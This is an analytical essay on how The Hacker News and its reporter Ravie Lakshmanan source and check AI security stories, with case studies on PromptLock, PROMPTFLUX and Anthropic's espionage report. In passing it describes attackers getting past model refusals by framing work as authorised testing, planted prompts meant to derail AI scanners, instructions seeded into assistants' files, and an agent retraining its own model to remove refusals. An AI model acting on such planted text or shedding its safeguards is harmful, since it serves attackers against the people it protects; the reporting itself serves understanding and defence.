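# How Ravie Lakshmanan Sources AI Security News

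## Who is Ravie Lakshmanan, and how does The Hacker News work?

Ravie Lakshmanan is a journalist at The Hacker News (THN), a trade news site for cybersecurity professionals. The site is unrelated to Hacker News, the discussion forum run by the start-up investor Y Combinator. Lakshmanan writes about software flaws, data thefts, espionage, malware and AI, both as a tool for attackers and as a product with security flaws. Much of the AI coverage retells findings first published by security companies, AI laboratories, university groups or government teams.

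Ravie Lakshmanan's personal page lists a bachelor's degree in computer science from Amrita School of Engineering and a dual master's degree in journalism and computer science from Columbia University. He wrote software for Infosys, an IT services company, and for the bank Goldman Sachs. After graduating, he worked as a data journalist at *Financial Planning*, where he covered financial technology and cryptocurrencies, and built news products for the Indian site Scroll.in. The page links to small machine-learning projects, including a spam filter, an image classifier and a neural network that summarises news articles. Having built these, he can probably read the technical report behind a story and not only its press release. The page also lists a job as an analyst at Logically, where he researched disinformation, and a newsletter called Zero-day, but it is undated, so these two roles may not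 be current.

Before THN, he reported for The Next Web, a technology news site. One page of the site's *All Articles By Ravie Lakshmanan* archive lists ten of his stories, most of them about data leaks, spyware and privacy. One of them, *Fraudsters deepfake CEO’s voice to trick manager into transferring $243,000* (2019), is an early AI crime story. It describes how criminals used commercial voice-generating software to pose as the head of a German company and persuade a manager at its British energy subsidiary to send them money. The *Wall Street Journal* had already reported the case, and he credited the newspaper near the top of his story.

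### The site and its readers

The Hacker News (THN) began on 1 November 2010, according to a seventh-birthday post in its *Anniversary* category. On its *About* page, the site claims 50 million readers a year and says 70 percent of its visitors are in North America and Europe. It describes them as heads of security, IT executives, chief executives and leaders of government agencies, along with the consultants, resellers and service companies that supply them. At the top of its pages, the site also claims more than 5.8 million followers.

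These are the site's own figures. The About page cites no outside audit and doesn't specify whether a "reader" is a person, a device or a visit, which can make a large difference to an annual total. The follower count appears next to links to THN's Twitter, LinkedIn and Facebook accounts. If it combines those networks, anyone who follows THN on all three is counted three times.

THN sells access to this audience, which is valuable whatever its true size because many of the people on that list decide which security products their organisations buy.

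### Five terms

A few recurring words in THN's stories bear on how much a reader can check. The examples here come from THN's topic listings, which do not name authors, so some may be by Lakshmanan's colleagues.

Varonis is a *vendor*, a company that sells security products or services. In an August 2026 item in The Hacker News' *AI Security* category, Varonis researchers disclosed three flaws in the consumer version of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. One click on a prepared link could have pulled data out of the apps a user had connected to Copilot. Research like this helps Microsoft's customers and also advertises Varonis.

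A *threat intelligence firm* tracks attackers and publishes reports on them. It can be an independent company or a unit inside a vendor. CloudSEK, for example, obtained a dataset built from about 434,000 files that attackers had captured through two malicious releases of LiteLLM, a software package that AI developers use. The firm used the dataset to list more than 2,500 organisations whose secrets might have leaked. CloudSEK attributed the material to confidential sources, which limits how well others can verify its origin.

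A *CERT*, or computer emergency response team, issues warnings about attacks and flaws. Governments often run these teams. India's, CERT-In, warned the country's banks, financial companies and insurers about an attacker using publicly available AI hacking tools, according to a 5 November 2026 item in The Hacker News' *artificial intelligence* category. A CERT has no product to sell, but it may publish as little of its evidence as a company does.

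A *preprint* is a research paper made public before peer review, but outsiders can at least read its method. Researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and at the Swiss university EPFL released one on 10 August 2026. They wrote instructions that copy themselves from one AI agent (a program that uses a model to carry out tasks) to the next, and tested them in simulated groups of agents. A one-paragraph warning in an agent's standing instructions cut the spread to almost nothing.

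*Telemetry*, the data that a vendor's products collect from customers' machines, is harder to examine because normally only the vendor can recount it. For example, a story about malware hidden in fake Minecraft downloads included McAfee Labs' count of more than 6,300 blocked attempts to reach malicious sites.

### How company material arrives without payment

Companies can offer The Hacker News their research for free. On its contact page, the site invites press releases, expert comment on stories in progress and suggestions for guest posts, and gives a dedicated press address for all three. It asks that the material be timely, credible and relevant to its audience. Tips about new attacks and undisclosed breaches go to a general mailbox and two named ones, one of which is Lakshmanan's. Sources who need privacy can arrange to use Signal, Telegram or ProtonMail.

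The contact page lists advertising separately, with its own link to prices and formats, so a vendor can pitch a new finding to Lakshmanan without buying anything. The page doesn't show how many of his stories start with a pitch and how many start with his own reading of company blogs and government warnings.

### What companies can buy

The Hacker News' *Advertising Deliverables Guidelines* list eleven formats. Some are clearly advertisements, such as monthly banners or a full-screen notice shown to every visitor for 24 hours and reserved for one advertiser at a time. Others are closer to the journalism. An advertiser can rent a slot in the main news feed, either rotating among the second, third and fourth positions or fixed at the seventh. It can also pay for a webinar under THN's name and receive the registration data afterwards. The guidelines don't list prices, so they don't show which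 format brings in the most money.

The Organic Article is the format that most resembles reporting. A security company writes the piece and sends it to THN's advertising desk at least three days in advance. It then appears in the homepage's main feed "alongside regular articles" and moves down as newer items arrive. The text must be original, unpublished, accurate, in the third person and between 300 and 3,000 words long, with no more than three links to the company's website or promotional pages. It can also link to credible sources, but not to competing news sites. The company may also ask for remarketing pixels, small trackers that let it show ads to the same readers later on other sites.

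Advertisers may not name competitors or compare or review products in an Organic Article. The rule keeps companies from using the feed to attack one another. It also means that a reader who learns about a problem from such an article won't find out there who else sells a remedy or whether a rival product works better. THN reviews all submissions for relevance, accuracy and quality and may send them back for revision, so advertisers cannot publish whatever they like. The guidelines do not describe how the reviewers check accuracy.

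A second paid format, Expert Insights, allows up to 5,000 words or a video of up to 25 minutes. It has its own section, and the contributor must supply a name, job title, short biography, photograph and company logo. The rules for Organic Articles don't require any of these.

From The Hacker News feed alone, a reader cannot reliably tell a paid article from an unpaid contribution. On 28 November 2026, an advertising card on the homepage named its advertiser, the company Reco. Directly after it came "How to Keep Your Security Picture Current When Attackers Move at AI Speed", an essay on security metrics in the style of a company blog. Like the news reports around it, the essay had a date and two topic tags, with no mark of payment beside them. It may not be an advertisement, since THN also accepts guest posts and an unpaid one would look the same in the feed. The article page might carry a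 label, but the guidelines don't require one.

The web address doesn't distinguish product coverage from news either. An older page of links from The Hacker News, apparently samples for advertisers, includes a 2021 product overview for the vendor Cynet and a 2022 hands-on review of Stellar Cyber. Their addresses follow the same year-and-month pattern as those of the news stories.

Organic Articles and Expert Insights are not Lakshmanan's reporting, so they are not a fair basis for judging his work. But advertisements can appear on the same page as his byline. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026) of 9 November carries his name and has an advertisement between its lead item and the rest of the week's news. The advertisement is for Chainguard, a software security company, and offers a free 30-day trial. THN sells that position as a standard format, which also runs in the email and LinkedIn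 editions of the recap.

Vendors are therefore both customers and sources for THN, but the sale of advertising does not show that being a customer helps a vendor as a source. Evidence of influence would be something like consistently gentler coverage of advertisers than of similar companies, or a story that editors changed after an advertiser complained. The guidelines and news listings contain no such evidence, but they don't rule out influence either, because they record what THN offers for sale and not what happens between its advertising desk and its reporters.

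### How much Lakshmanan writes

A story counts as bylined here if Lakshmanan's name appears on the page itself. The metadata that search engines read can't identify his stories, because THN lists itself as the author. In The Hacker News' *Attackers Target Unpatched CryptoPayment Gateway Flaw That Can Expose Wallet Credentials* (2026), a short report on a flawed WordPress plug-in, his name appears under the headline, but the metadata lists only "The Hacker News". The topic listings omit authors, so an exact total would require opening every article, but the listings do provide an upper limit on his AI stories for a single week.

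The artificial intelligence category of The Hacker News lists 17 items for 4 to 10 November 2026. Four read like company contributions: an essay on network data, another on securing AI agents, a roundup of threats based on one vendor's analyses, and a first-person comment on AI and open-source software. That leaves at most 13 AI-tagged news items that Lakshmanan could have written that week, or just under two a day. He certainly wrote one, the *Weekly Recap*, but the listing doesn't show how many of the others he wrote.

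The range is only a rough guide. THN applies the AI tag loosely. The recap led with a flaw in OpenSSH, a common tool for remote logins, and another tagged story covered flaws that Anthropic had found with Claude in Xen, software that runs several virtual machines on one computer. The tag also leaves out work unrelated to AI, such as the WordPress report of 3 November, so he may have published more than 13 articles in total. And one article can contain many stories. The ThreatsDay bulletin of 5 November, a roundup with no author named in the listing, advertised three items in its headline and 17 more inside.

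## Where do the facts in the AI stories come from?

Most of the facts come from security companies. In a sample of seven AI news stories published under Lakshmanan's byline between 31 August and 3 December 2026, six reported findings from a security company or a threat intelligence unit. The seventh reported an AI company's account of an attack on itself. None began with an academic paper, a CERT, a court, the police or another news outlet.

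The seven stories are a convenience sample, chosen because they were easy to find and carried Lakshmanan's name. All of them concern attackers who use AI or try to confuse it, so threat intelligence firms were likely to be the main sources. A sample of stories about flaws in AI products would probably include more academics and AI laboratories. Stored copies of web articles can also be cut off before the end, so the counts of outside comment and of answers to THN are minimums.

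### Evidence from the attackers' own servers

Four of the seven stories rest at least partly on files that attackers left on servers open to the internet. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) relies on SOCRadar, a threat intelligence firm that found the working directory of a Russian-speaking criminal who breaks into networks and sells the access. The directory held attack scripts, stolen data and logs of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. According to SOCRadar, one automated run scanned 4,708 targets and got into the administration panels of 429 WordPress sites.

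The CyberXero story cites a second organisation, the Spanish response team INCIBE-CERT, only through a link about one of the software flaws. The linked notice supports the claim that the flaw exists, but not SOCRadar's account of who exploited it.

Eleven days later Lakshmanan reported another SOCRadar discovery in The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026). This server belonged to partners of two ransomware groups, which steal or lock data and demand payment. It had logged 8,257 messages across 133 sessions with AI models. Lakshmanan lists seven software flaws from the operators' records, each with a link to the US government's vulnerability database. He also keeps SOCRadar's distinctions between the three flaws the attackers had exploited, a fourth they had prepared to use without a confirmed break-in, and the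 rest, for which they had only developed or mentioned attacks.

Both SOCRadar stories describe attackers who got around a model's refusals by presenting the work as an authorised security test. The later story links to the earlier one when it describes this trick, which shows that SOCRadar has seen it twice but not that a second firm has seen it. The earlier story links to a February item about a Google report, apparently for the same trick, so a reader who follows both links can reach another source.

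The AI company in the sample is Perplexity, which runs an AI search service. In The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026), Lakshmanan combines the company's blog post with a post on X by its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas. The blog post describes about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes at one point in a two-week attack, from an operator who used more than 40 throwaway accounts. Srinivas adds that the attacking AI agent guessed 28,000 addresses on Perplexity's systems and made 3,681 attempts to find files in cloud storage. Both posts come from Perplexity, which has a commercial interest in the story because it credits its own agent product, Perplexity Computer, with noticing the attack first.

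The headline's other claim, about two more victims, appears to rest on an exposed server holding more than 10,000 of the attacker's files. Perplexity didn't name the two companies, so other reporters can't check the claim with them. The word "reportedly" in the headline marks the claim as uncertain, but the page's description for search engines and social networks omits the word and presents the credential thefts as fact.

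Only one story in the sample has a second source for its central claim. *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) draws on what Lakshmanan called two independent analyses, by the security companies CloudSEK and Gambit Security. Both companies studied exposed infrastructure belonging to the Aurora ransomware group and found that its members used Cursor, an AI programming assistant, in their attacks. If they examined the same server, each company's analysis is a check on the other's interpretation, but misleading files could have led both to the same mistake.

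The Aurora story also shows how much the numbers in such reports depend on what a firm chose to count. CloudSEK found activity against more than 20 organisations in nine countries, but the headline figure of 10 includes only those against which the operators used Cursor for hands-on exploitation. The tracking site Ransomware.Live lists 33 victims of the group, whether or not it used AI against them. Lakshmanan cites the site, along with the security companies CYFIRMA and Black Hills Information Security, for the group's history. These three sources help establish that Aurora exists and how it attacks, but provide no evidence about its use of Cursor.

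### Press releases and technical reports

THN accepts both press releases and technical reports at its press address. Both come from interested parties, but a technical report can contain evidence that others can test.

The Hacker News' *Claimed Bug Bounty Hunter Likely Used LLM to Build PhantomRaven npm Stealer* (2026) contains claims of both sorts. PhantomRaven is malware that collects secrets from programmers' machines and spread through npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. The security company CrowdStrike concluded with high confidence that the malware's developer had written it with a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Its evidence was wordy comments, leftover placeholder code and statistical patterns in the text. Another analyst with a copy of the malware can check for the same signs but may interpret them differently. The story helps by naming two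 of the packages, although the accounts that published them are no longer accessible.

CrowdStrike also inferred that the operator used the stolen data only to find flaws and claim rewards for reporting them, because the firm had not seen the data on criminal markets. That inference depends on how much of those markets CrowdStrike can observe, which readers cannot judge.

The other sources in the PhantomRaven story don't settle either point. Koi Security and DCODX had flagged the malware in October 2025, in a campaign of more than 100 packages. Lakshmanan cites them for its existence and spread, but not on whether an LLM wrote it. He also quotes Maddie Stewart, a "security researcher," without naming an employer, so readers can't tell whether Stewart works for CrowdStrike. He gives no source for the article's broadest claim, that attackers are increasingly adopting LLMs and saving time and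 effort as a result.

Other security teams can also partly check reports on exposed servers. THN's coverage of SOCRadar's and Perplexity's findings included the servers' internet addresses, which teams can search for in their own records. They can't check Perplexity's count of 48,000 requests this way because only Perplexity holds the logs.

### A story built from posts on X

The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026), published on 1 September, has more named sources than most of the sample. It begins with posts on X by ESET, a Slovak security company. ESET had found a malicious script, used against a target in Ukraine, that contained a request for help in making a nuclear weapon. The request was written as a comment, which has no effect when the script runs. ESET said the attackers wanted an AI tool examining the file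 to react to the dangerous request and stop before it reached the malicious code. ESET called the technique GuardBreaker and attributed the script to UAC-0099, a group it considers aligned with Russia.

Lakshmanan adds that CERT-UA, Ukraine's government response team, had warned in late July that UAC-0099 was spreading a new version of MATCHBOIL, the program this script installs. The link for that warning leads to an earlier THN story rather than to CERT-UA's original.

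A section headed "Not the First Time" covers other attackers. In June, a set of software packages carried fake text about biological and nuclear weapons, also meant to make AI scanners refuse to continue. Lakshmanan links to an earlier THN story about this and to an analysis by Endor Labs, a software security company, and quotes Socket, another such company. Socket said cautiously that the trick could work in "weak pipelines", meaning systems that feed a file to a model without marking it as untrusted. Lakshmanan cites the security company Zscaler, also with a link, for attributing earlier attacks in that series to a criminal group called TeamPCP, and adds that the attackers' code has since leaked, which makes later attacks harder to attribute.

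The article then covers a recent compromise of an npm package, with links to Socket and StepSecurity. For the arrest of two alleged TeamPCP members in Australia, it cites an earlier THN story, the Australian broadcaster ABC and the security journalist Brian Krebs's site. The word "authorities" links to the ABC's report, not to a police statement.

That makes at least eight outside organisations or outlets, counting CERT-UA, and five links to THN's own archive. But the headline's claim rests on ESET alone, the only source that connects UAC-0099 to the nuclear weapon comment. CERT-UA supports the claim that the group uses MATCHBOIL. Endor Labs and Socket show that other attackers had tried something similar, which makes ESET's reading of the comment more plausible. None of them reports testing this script against an AI scanner. ESET described what the attackers intended, and the headline accurately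 gives disruption as their aim without claiming that it worked.

The extra sources are still useful because they show that the idea was at least two months old. But a reader who judged confirmation by the number of links would badly overrate the evidence for the new finding.

### A story with answers from its source

The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) appeared a week later. It is based on a report by Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), and has fewer outside voices and more direct contact with its source. In the headline case, a financially motivated group used several cooperating AI agents to collect thousands of login credentials in under six hours. The report also covers thefts of AI models and research, a suspected Chinese group that ran its own model inside compromised cloud systems, and attempts to copy the abilities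 of Google's models, which make Google a target as well as the investigator.

Two passages go beyond the published report. One is a statement from GTIG's chief analyst, John Hultquist, which Lakshmanan marks as "shared with The Hacker News". Hultquist said it was now safe to assume that every attacker uses AI in some way. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* includes the same sentence, although "shared with" might suggest an exclusive. GTIG evidently gave the quotation to more than one outlet, or published it somewhere both could find it. The statement is also the least testable in the story, because it is a senior analyst's judgement and no count is given to support it.

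The other passage is more useful. TeamPCP, the group from the previous week's story, had used two programs to steal credentials, SANDCLOCK and DUSTMAKER, and GTIG told THN how they differ. SANDCLOCK, from March and April 2026, was mainly written in Python and designed for Linux. DUSTMAKER, in use from April, works across operating systems and targets the automated systems that build and release software. Only DUSTMAKER tampers with AI assistants' files or plants instructions to mislead them. Defenders can use these details to work out which program matters for which systems, and a malware analyst with samples could check them.

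The answers clarify Google's finding but don't confirm it, since they come from the unit that made it. Where Google mentions planted instructions, Lakshmanan links to his UAC-0099 story as an example of the technique, but the attackers in that story's headline are a different group from the users of DUSTMAKER.

In the comparison of the seven stories below, "second party" means someone other than the original source who supports or disputes the central claim. Sources that only give background don't count.

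| Story | Originating source | Main evidence | Direct contact with THN | Second party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, 31 August | CloudSEK and Gambit Security | Exposed attacker infrastructure | None found | Yes |
| UAC-0099, 1 September | ESET | Comment in a malicious script | None found | None found |
| Google, 8 September | GTIG | Google's investigations | Statement and answers | None found |
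| PhantomRaven, 18 September | CrowdStrike | Malware code | None found | None found |
| CyberXero, 12 October | SOCRadar | Exposed attacker server | None found | None found |
| Ransomware affiliates, 23 October | SOCRadar | Exposed attacker server | None found | None found |
| Perplexity, 3 December | Perplexity | Its own logs and an exposed attacker server | None found | None found |

One story in seven includes a second party, and one in seven includes answers given to THN. None clearly shows that findings were shared in advance, because Hultquist's statement was a comment on a report, not the report itself.

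### The ThreatsDay bulletin

Lakshmanan also writes in a format that leaves little room for a second source. Each item in ThreatsDay, the weekly roundup, has a short label, a headline and one dense paragraph, usually with a quotation and a link. The headline of The Hacker News' *ThreatsDay* (2026) bulletin for 17 September lists three subjects and 22 more stories, or 25 in all. The 12 November edition advertised 20. The seven stories above exclude the bulletin because a single edition has more items than that.

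Each of the first three items in the September edition relies on one company's research. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat intelligence unit, described a service that spreads other criminals' malware for a fee, partly through gaming YouTube channels. Oasis Security, a vendor, reported attacks on servers running LocalAI, software for hosting AI models on one's own machines. Irregular, an AI security company, found that an agent given a routine software repair task could retrain the model that powered it, which in some cases removed the model's trained refusals.

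According to the Oasis item, the attackers' records listed 230 of 243 unprotected LocalAI servers as exploitable, and Oasis said that other logs had "independently confirmed" full control of 23. "Independently" is easy to misread here because it refers to another set of records, not another investigator. Both links in the item lead to a page on a different company's site, Hunt.io, and the page's address mentions other malware and Central Asia. This looks like an editing mistake, but it matters because readers of a one-paragraph summary rely mainly on the link to find the evidence.

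### Sources outside the sample

The Hacker News (THN) topic listings provide a wider sample, though not only of Lakshmanan's work. The AI security listing, with items from 11 August to 18 November, and the artificial intelligence listing, with items from 10 to 17 November, together contain 29 separate news items, excluding company essays, webinars, roundups and one duplicate.

Security companies and threat intelligence teams were the original source for 14 of the 29 stories, and technology companies reporting on their own products, breaches or research were the source for another 10. Two stories came from research papers and two from US agencies, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. One has no clear origin in its opening lines. Vendors are still the largest group, but their share is smaller than in the bylined sample.

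Advance sharing is also easier to find here. Five of the 29 summaries mention a report "shared with The Hacker News": two from the browser security company Island and one each from Oasis Security, Arctic Wolf and Google. Only the Oasis item and one of the Island items specify that the report was shared before publication. Three summaries mention answers given to The Hacker News. In one case, the security company Adversa AI had described a way to steal chat data from Grok, xAI's chatbot, without giving a success rate. Adversa told The Hacker News that it had tried the attack 20 times since June and succeeded 40 percent of the time. Without that answer, a reader could have assumed that the attack always worked.

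None of the bylined AI stories starts from research by Check Point or Kaspersky, two large security companies. Unit 42 appears only in the ThreatsDay item, which is not about AI. The AI security listing gives no author for a story from Trend Micro's business unit TrendAI about a Linux backdoor with AI features, or for the story on the Anthropic and EPFL preprint. CERTs appear in two bylined stories, but as background. Lakshmanan may well have written AI stories from all of these sources, since seven articles are a small part of his output.

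### Comparison with general news

Journalists often rely on material supplied to them. Justin Lewis, Andrew Williams and Bob Franklin of Cardiff University measured this in *A Compromised Fourth Estate?* (2008). They looked for the press releases and news agency copy behind 2,207 articles from British national newspapers and 402 radio and television reports. They traced 19 percent of the newspaper stories wholly or mainly to public relations material. With agency copy included, the figure was 60 percent.

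All seven stories in the Lakshmanan sample began with something that an interested company had published. This result and the Cardiff team's don't measure quite the same thing. The Cardiff team looked for stories whose content came mostly from supplied text, while the count here is based on who made the central finding. It would include a story even if the reporter had read a vendor's analysis, questioned its authors and rewritten it from scratch.

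The subject also explains part of the gap. A political reporter can attend a debate or call a rival party, but the victim, the attacker or a company that collects such material usually has the evidence of a computer attack. A reporter often learns of the attack only because one of them chose to publish.

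## How much is checked before and after publication?

Readers can see few checks in THN's AI stories when they first appear. In the best-documented cases, outsiders later supplied the information that changed the story. A reporter who depends on one company's evidence can still test it in several ways, listed below in rough order of strength.

| Step | What it can establish | What a reader can see |
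|---|---|---|
| Attributing the claim | Who is responsible for it | The source's name |
| Linking to the original | Whether the story matches its source | The link and the page behind it |
| Asking the source questions | Missing details, and how sure the source is | Only the answers that the reporter prints |
| Seeking the affected company's reply | Whether the company confirms or disputes the claim, or has fixed the problem | A reply, or a line noting that none came |
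| Asking an outside expert | Whether the claim is plausible and how much it matters | The expert's comment |
| Reproducing the finding | Whether the file, flaw or attack behaves as described | An account of a second test |

Readers can see whether a story includes attribution and links, but they can't always see the other steps. A reporter may question a company and print none of the answers, or drop a story because an expert thought it weak. Of the seven bylined stories in the sample, only one includes answers given to THN and only one includes a second party, but Lakshmanan may have asked others whose answers weren't printed.

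The order is rough because the steps check different things. Running a malicious file shows what it does but not who wrote it, while a short reply from a victim can settle whether a break-in happened. A reporter often can't get that reply, because the security company that reports the attack doesn't name the victims.

Following a link is the easiest check for readers to make, provided it leads to the right page. The ThreatsDay item on LocalAI servers in The Hacker News may have the wrong link, since it links to Hunt.io instead of Oasis Security. The item describes data stolen from a workstation associated with the Thai military and 127 records of Amazon cloud credentials, which don't obviously fit the Central Asian subject of the Hunt.io page. The link could still be right, because the Hunt.io article might also discuss the LocalAI attacks. One doubtful link in a bulletin of 25 items isn't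 enough to show how often The Hacker News makes such mistakes. Readers can still search for the original report because the item names Oasis.

### PromptLock

On the morning of 26 August 2025, ESET researcher Anton Cherepanov found a kind of malware he had never seen before. ESET announced it later that day as the first known AI-powered ransomware, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flagged AI-Powered Ransomware Was NYU’s Work* (2025). The company named it PromptLock.

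PromptLock contained written instructions for an AI model in place of the code that ordinary ransomware uses to steal or lock a victim's files. When it ran, it sent the instructions to gpt-oss:20b, a model that anyone can download from OpenAI, and executed the small programs that the model wrote in reply. These programs could differ each time, which would make the malware harder to recognise from known pieces of code.

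In its research post, ESET (2025) wrote that it had not seen PromptLock in actual attacks, that the malware was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work, and that its function for destroying files appeared to be missing. In a press release on 27 August, ESET (2025) repeated that it considered the malware a proof of concept, but added that the threat it represented was "very real".

THN published its story the same day, under the headline *Someone Created First AI-Powered Ransomware Using OpenAI's gpt-oss:20b Model*. It mentions neither ESET nor the proof-of-concept caveat, so someone who read only the headline would take the claim as established. THN's feed credits the story to the site rather than a person, so the story is evidence of THN's practice but may or may not be Lakshmanan's work.

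The article itself is more careful. The Hacker News (2025) attributed the discovery to ESET in the first sentence and gave the proof-of-concept assessment in the sixth paragraph. It also printed ESET's answer that someone in the United States had uploaded the files on 25 August to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files with many antivirus products. The upload was a clue to the malware's origin but not enough to identify its author.

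THN quoted no outside expert on whether a PromptLock attack would work. SecurityWeek's article on PromptLock reported doubts from security researchers, who said the attack needed a poorly protected network and access to a running AI model, which most victims' computers are not powerful enough to host. THN did not mention the difficulty of hosting the model, but it included ESET's answer that an attacker could connect the victim's network to a model running elsewhere.

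THN also left out that the Bitcoin address in PromptLock's instructions traced back to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025). A criminal who wanted to collect a ransom would be unlikely to use that address, so this was a further sign that PromptLock was a test.

### The authors come forward

Professor Ramesh Karri's team at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering built PromptLock to find out whether a language model could run a whole ransomware attack. Md Raz, a doctoral student and the study's lead author, told CyberScoop in *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that the team had uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal during final testing. The researchers had not clearly marked the files as academic work, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*.

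In the NYU tests, AI models correctly flagged between 63 and 96 percent of sensitive files, depending on the type of system. A complete attack would have cost about 70 US cents at commercial prices for AI models. But *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) acknowledges that the prototype could not spread through a network or persist on a machine, and that it lacked advanced ways to avoid detection.

NYU's and ESET's dates don't quite match. NYU's *Cybersecurity News and Insights* page dates the announcement of the study to 28 August, the day after THN's story, so THN probably couldn't have connected the study to the ransomware when it published. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* puts ESET's discovery that the ransomware was NYU's two days after ESET's announcement, which would also be 28 August. ESET dated its update 3 September. Either ESET knew for six days before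 it updated its post, or NYU's "two days" refers loosely to the release of the study.

In its update, ESET stood by its claim that the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. The company wrote that the NYU prototype "closely resembles" the samples, and that this supported its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept. ESET's claim is defensible if a laboratory prototype counts as ransomware.

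Some of the later coverage made ESET's mistake look bigger than it was. iTnews reported that ESET had assessed the files as functional ransomware made by malicious actors, although ESET had described them from the start as a likely proof of concept. Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "in the wild", which can mean that a file has turned up in public or that attackers have used it on victims. PromptLock was in the wild only in the first sense. Raz told CyberScoop that presenting the code as in the wild "really made coverage widespread".

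Other companies could check the technical part of ESET's claim because ESET published digital fingerprints of seven samples. *PromptLock PoC Ransomware*, an analysis by Splunk, another security software company, describes the same mechanism, a local model that writes scripts on demand. Such an analysis can confirm how the malware works but would not have revealed who wrote it, so the authors had to come forward themselves.

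### How three news sites handled the correction

The Hacker News updated its article on 3 September, the same day as ESET. It added a section at the end about the NYU study, with a quotation from Raz, and a note giving the date and the reason for the change. The section omits ESET's insistence that its original finding was still valid.

The text above the update still contradicts it. It says that nobody knows who is behind the malware, and that PromptLock is "another sign" that AI has made things easier for cybercriminals, including those without technical skills. University researchers made PromptLock, so it was not evidence of what unskilled criminals were doing. A reader who stops before the end won't learn that the conclusion's main example doesn't support it.

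Infosecurity Magazine added its own correction on 5 September, also at the end of its article. It explained the error more directly than THN did, saying that ESET mistook the files for criminal malware because it did not know they were academic. The article still opens by describing PromptLock as ransomware "currently in development".

SecurityWeek published a new article the following week, *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real*, so regular readers could see the correction in the headline. The article also described a real case in which a criminal used Anthropic's Claude Code to steal data and demand ransoms, and it included a comment from Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam. But SecurityWeek's first article carries no update, so someone who finds it through a search engine won't learn from it where PromptLock came from.

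THN's dated note is useful because it reaches people who find the old page later, while a new article reaches regular readers. The note would work better at the top, where ESET put its own update.

### Google and PROMPTFLUX

THN handled a disputed report differently in November 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group had found PROMPTFLUX, a malicious script that could use Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code to evade antivirus software. Its researchers found the script by searching VirusTotal uploads for code that contacted Gemini, according to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025).

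The Hacker News (2025) based its article on a report that Google had shared with it, and included the report's main caveats. PROMPTFLUX was still in development or testing and could not break into a victim's device or network. Its author had also disabled the function that made it rewrite itself. Google still took that function, and a log of the model's replies, as clear evidence that the author wanted a program that could change over time.

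The story also cites an outside critic, security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who wrote on LinkedIn that companies were exaggerating the importance of "AI slop malware". He argued that the script's instructions assumed Gemini already knew how to evade antivirus software, which it didn't. Nothing in the script ensured that a new version would differ from the last one or even run. Hutchins also pointed out that the rewriting function was switched off.

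Google and Hutchins agree on that last fact but disagree about what it means. Google's evidence supports a claim about what the author intended, while Hutchins questions whether the method would have worked. Sending the script's instructions to Gemini and scanning the results would test his objections, but THN reports no such test and no reply from Google to Hutchins.

The Hacker News (THN) probably added the criticism after first publishing *Google Uncovers PROMPTFLUX Malware That Uses Gemini AI to Rewrite Its Code*. A copy on another website, dated 5 November, lacks the two paragraphs about Hutchins. That website could have cut them, but its copy also lacks two small corrections in THN's current text, one of which changes "some aspect" to "some aspects". This suggests that the website copied an earlier version, which THN later edited.

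If so, THN improved the story without telling readers. The current page has no update note, so anyone who reads it now will assume that the first readers also saw the objections. THN clearly marked its PromptLock update, but two cases are too few to show which practice is normal. Both versions also wrongly describe APT41, a well-known Chinese hacking group, as Iranian.

### Anthropic's espionage report

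Later that month, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. According to Anthropic, the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while humans chose the targets and approved the main steps.

The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) attributes the percentage to Anthropic and includes the most important limitation in Anthropic's report, which is that Claude sometimes invented login credentials or presented public information as a secret discovery, making the attacks less effective. But the story states without attribution that the campaign was the first of its kind. As of 26 November, it included no outside critic and had not been updated.

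The security researcher Daniel Card called Anthropic's report a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Kevin Beaumont, another researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other organisations can look for in their own systems. A consultant quoted by The Stack made the same complaint and called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get more out of AI models than everyone else could.

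Beaumont's objection is the most useful of these because it concerns what outsiders could check. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the power of its models, as Card implied, but that doesn't make the report false. Tentler's doubt is less convincing now, because the attackers' logs that SOCRadar described in October 2026 show that criminals can get such help from AI models. The logs don't confirm Anthropic's percentage, though, which was for a different campaign a year earlier.

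In its original report, *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, Anthropic promised more such reports and openness about the threats it found. Its September 2026 threat report did include indicators of compromise, and security experts largely applauded it, according to Martin (2026) in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*. The new report met Beaumont's demand for later cases, though Martin noted that Anthropic still gave no overall figures for misuse.

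### Speed and repetition

Reporters have good reasons to publish a company's finding before outsiders confirm it. Only Anthropic could see what the attackers had asked Claude to do, so a reporter who insisted on independent confirmation would have had to ignore the report. Clear attribution at least lets readers take the company's interest into account.

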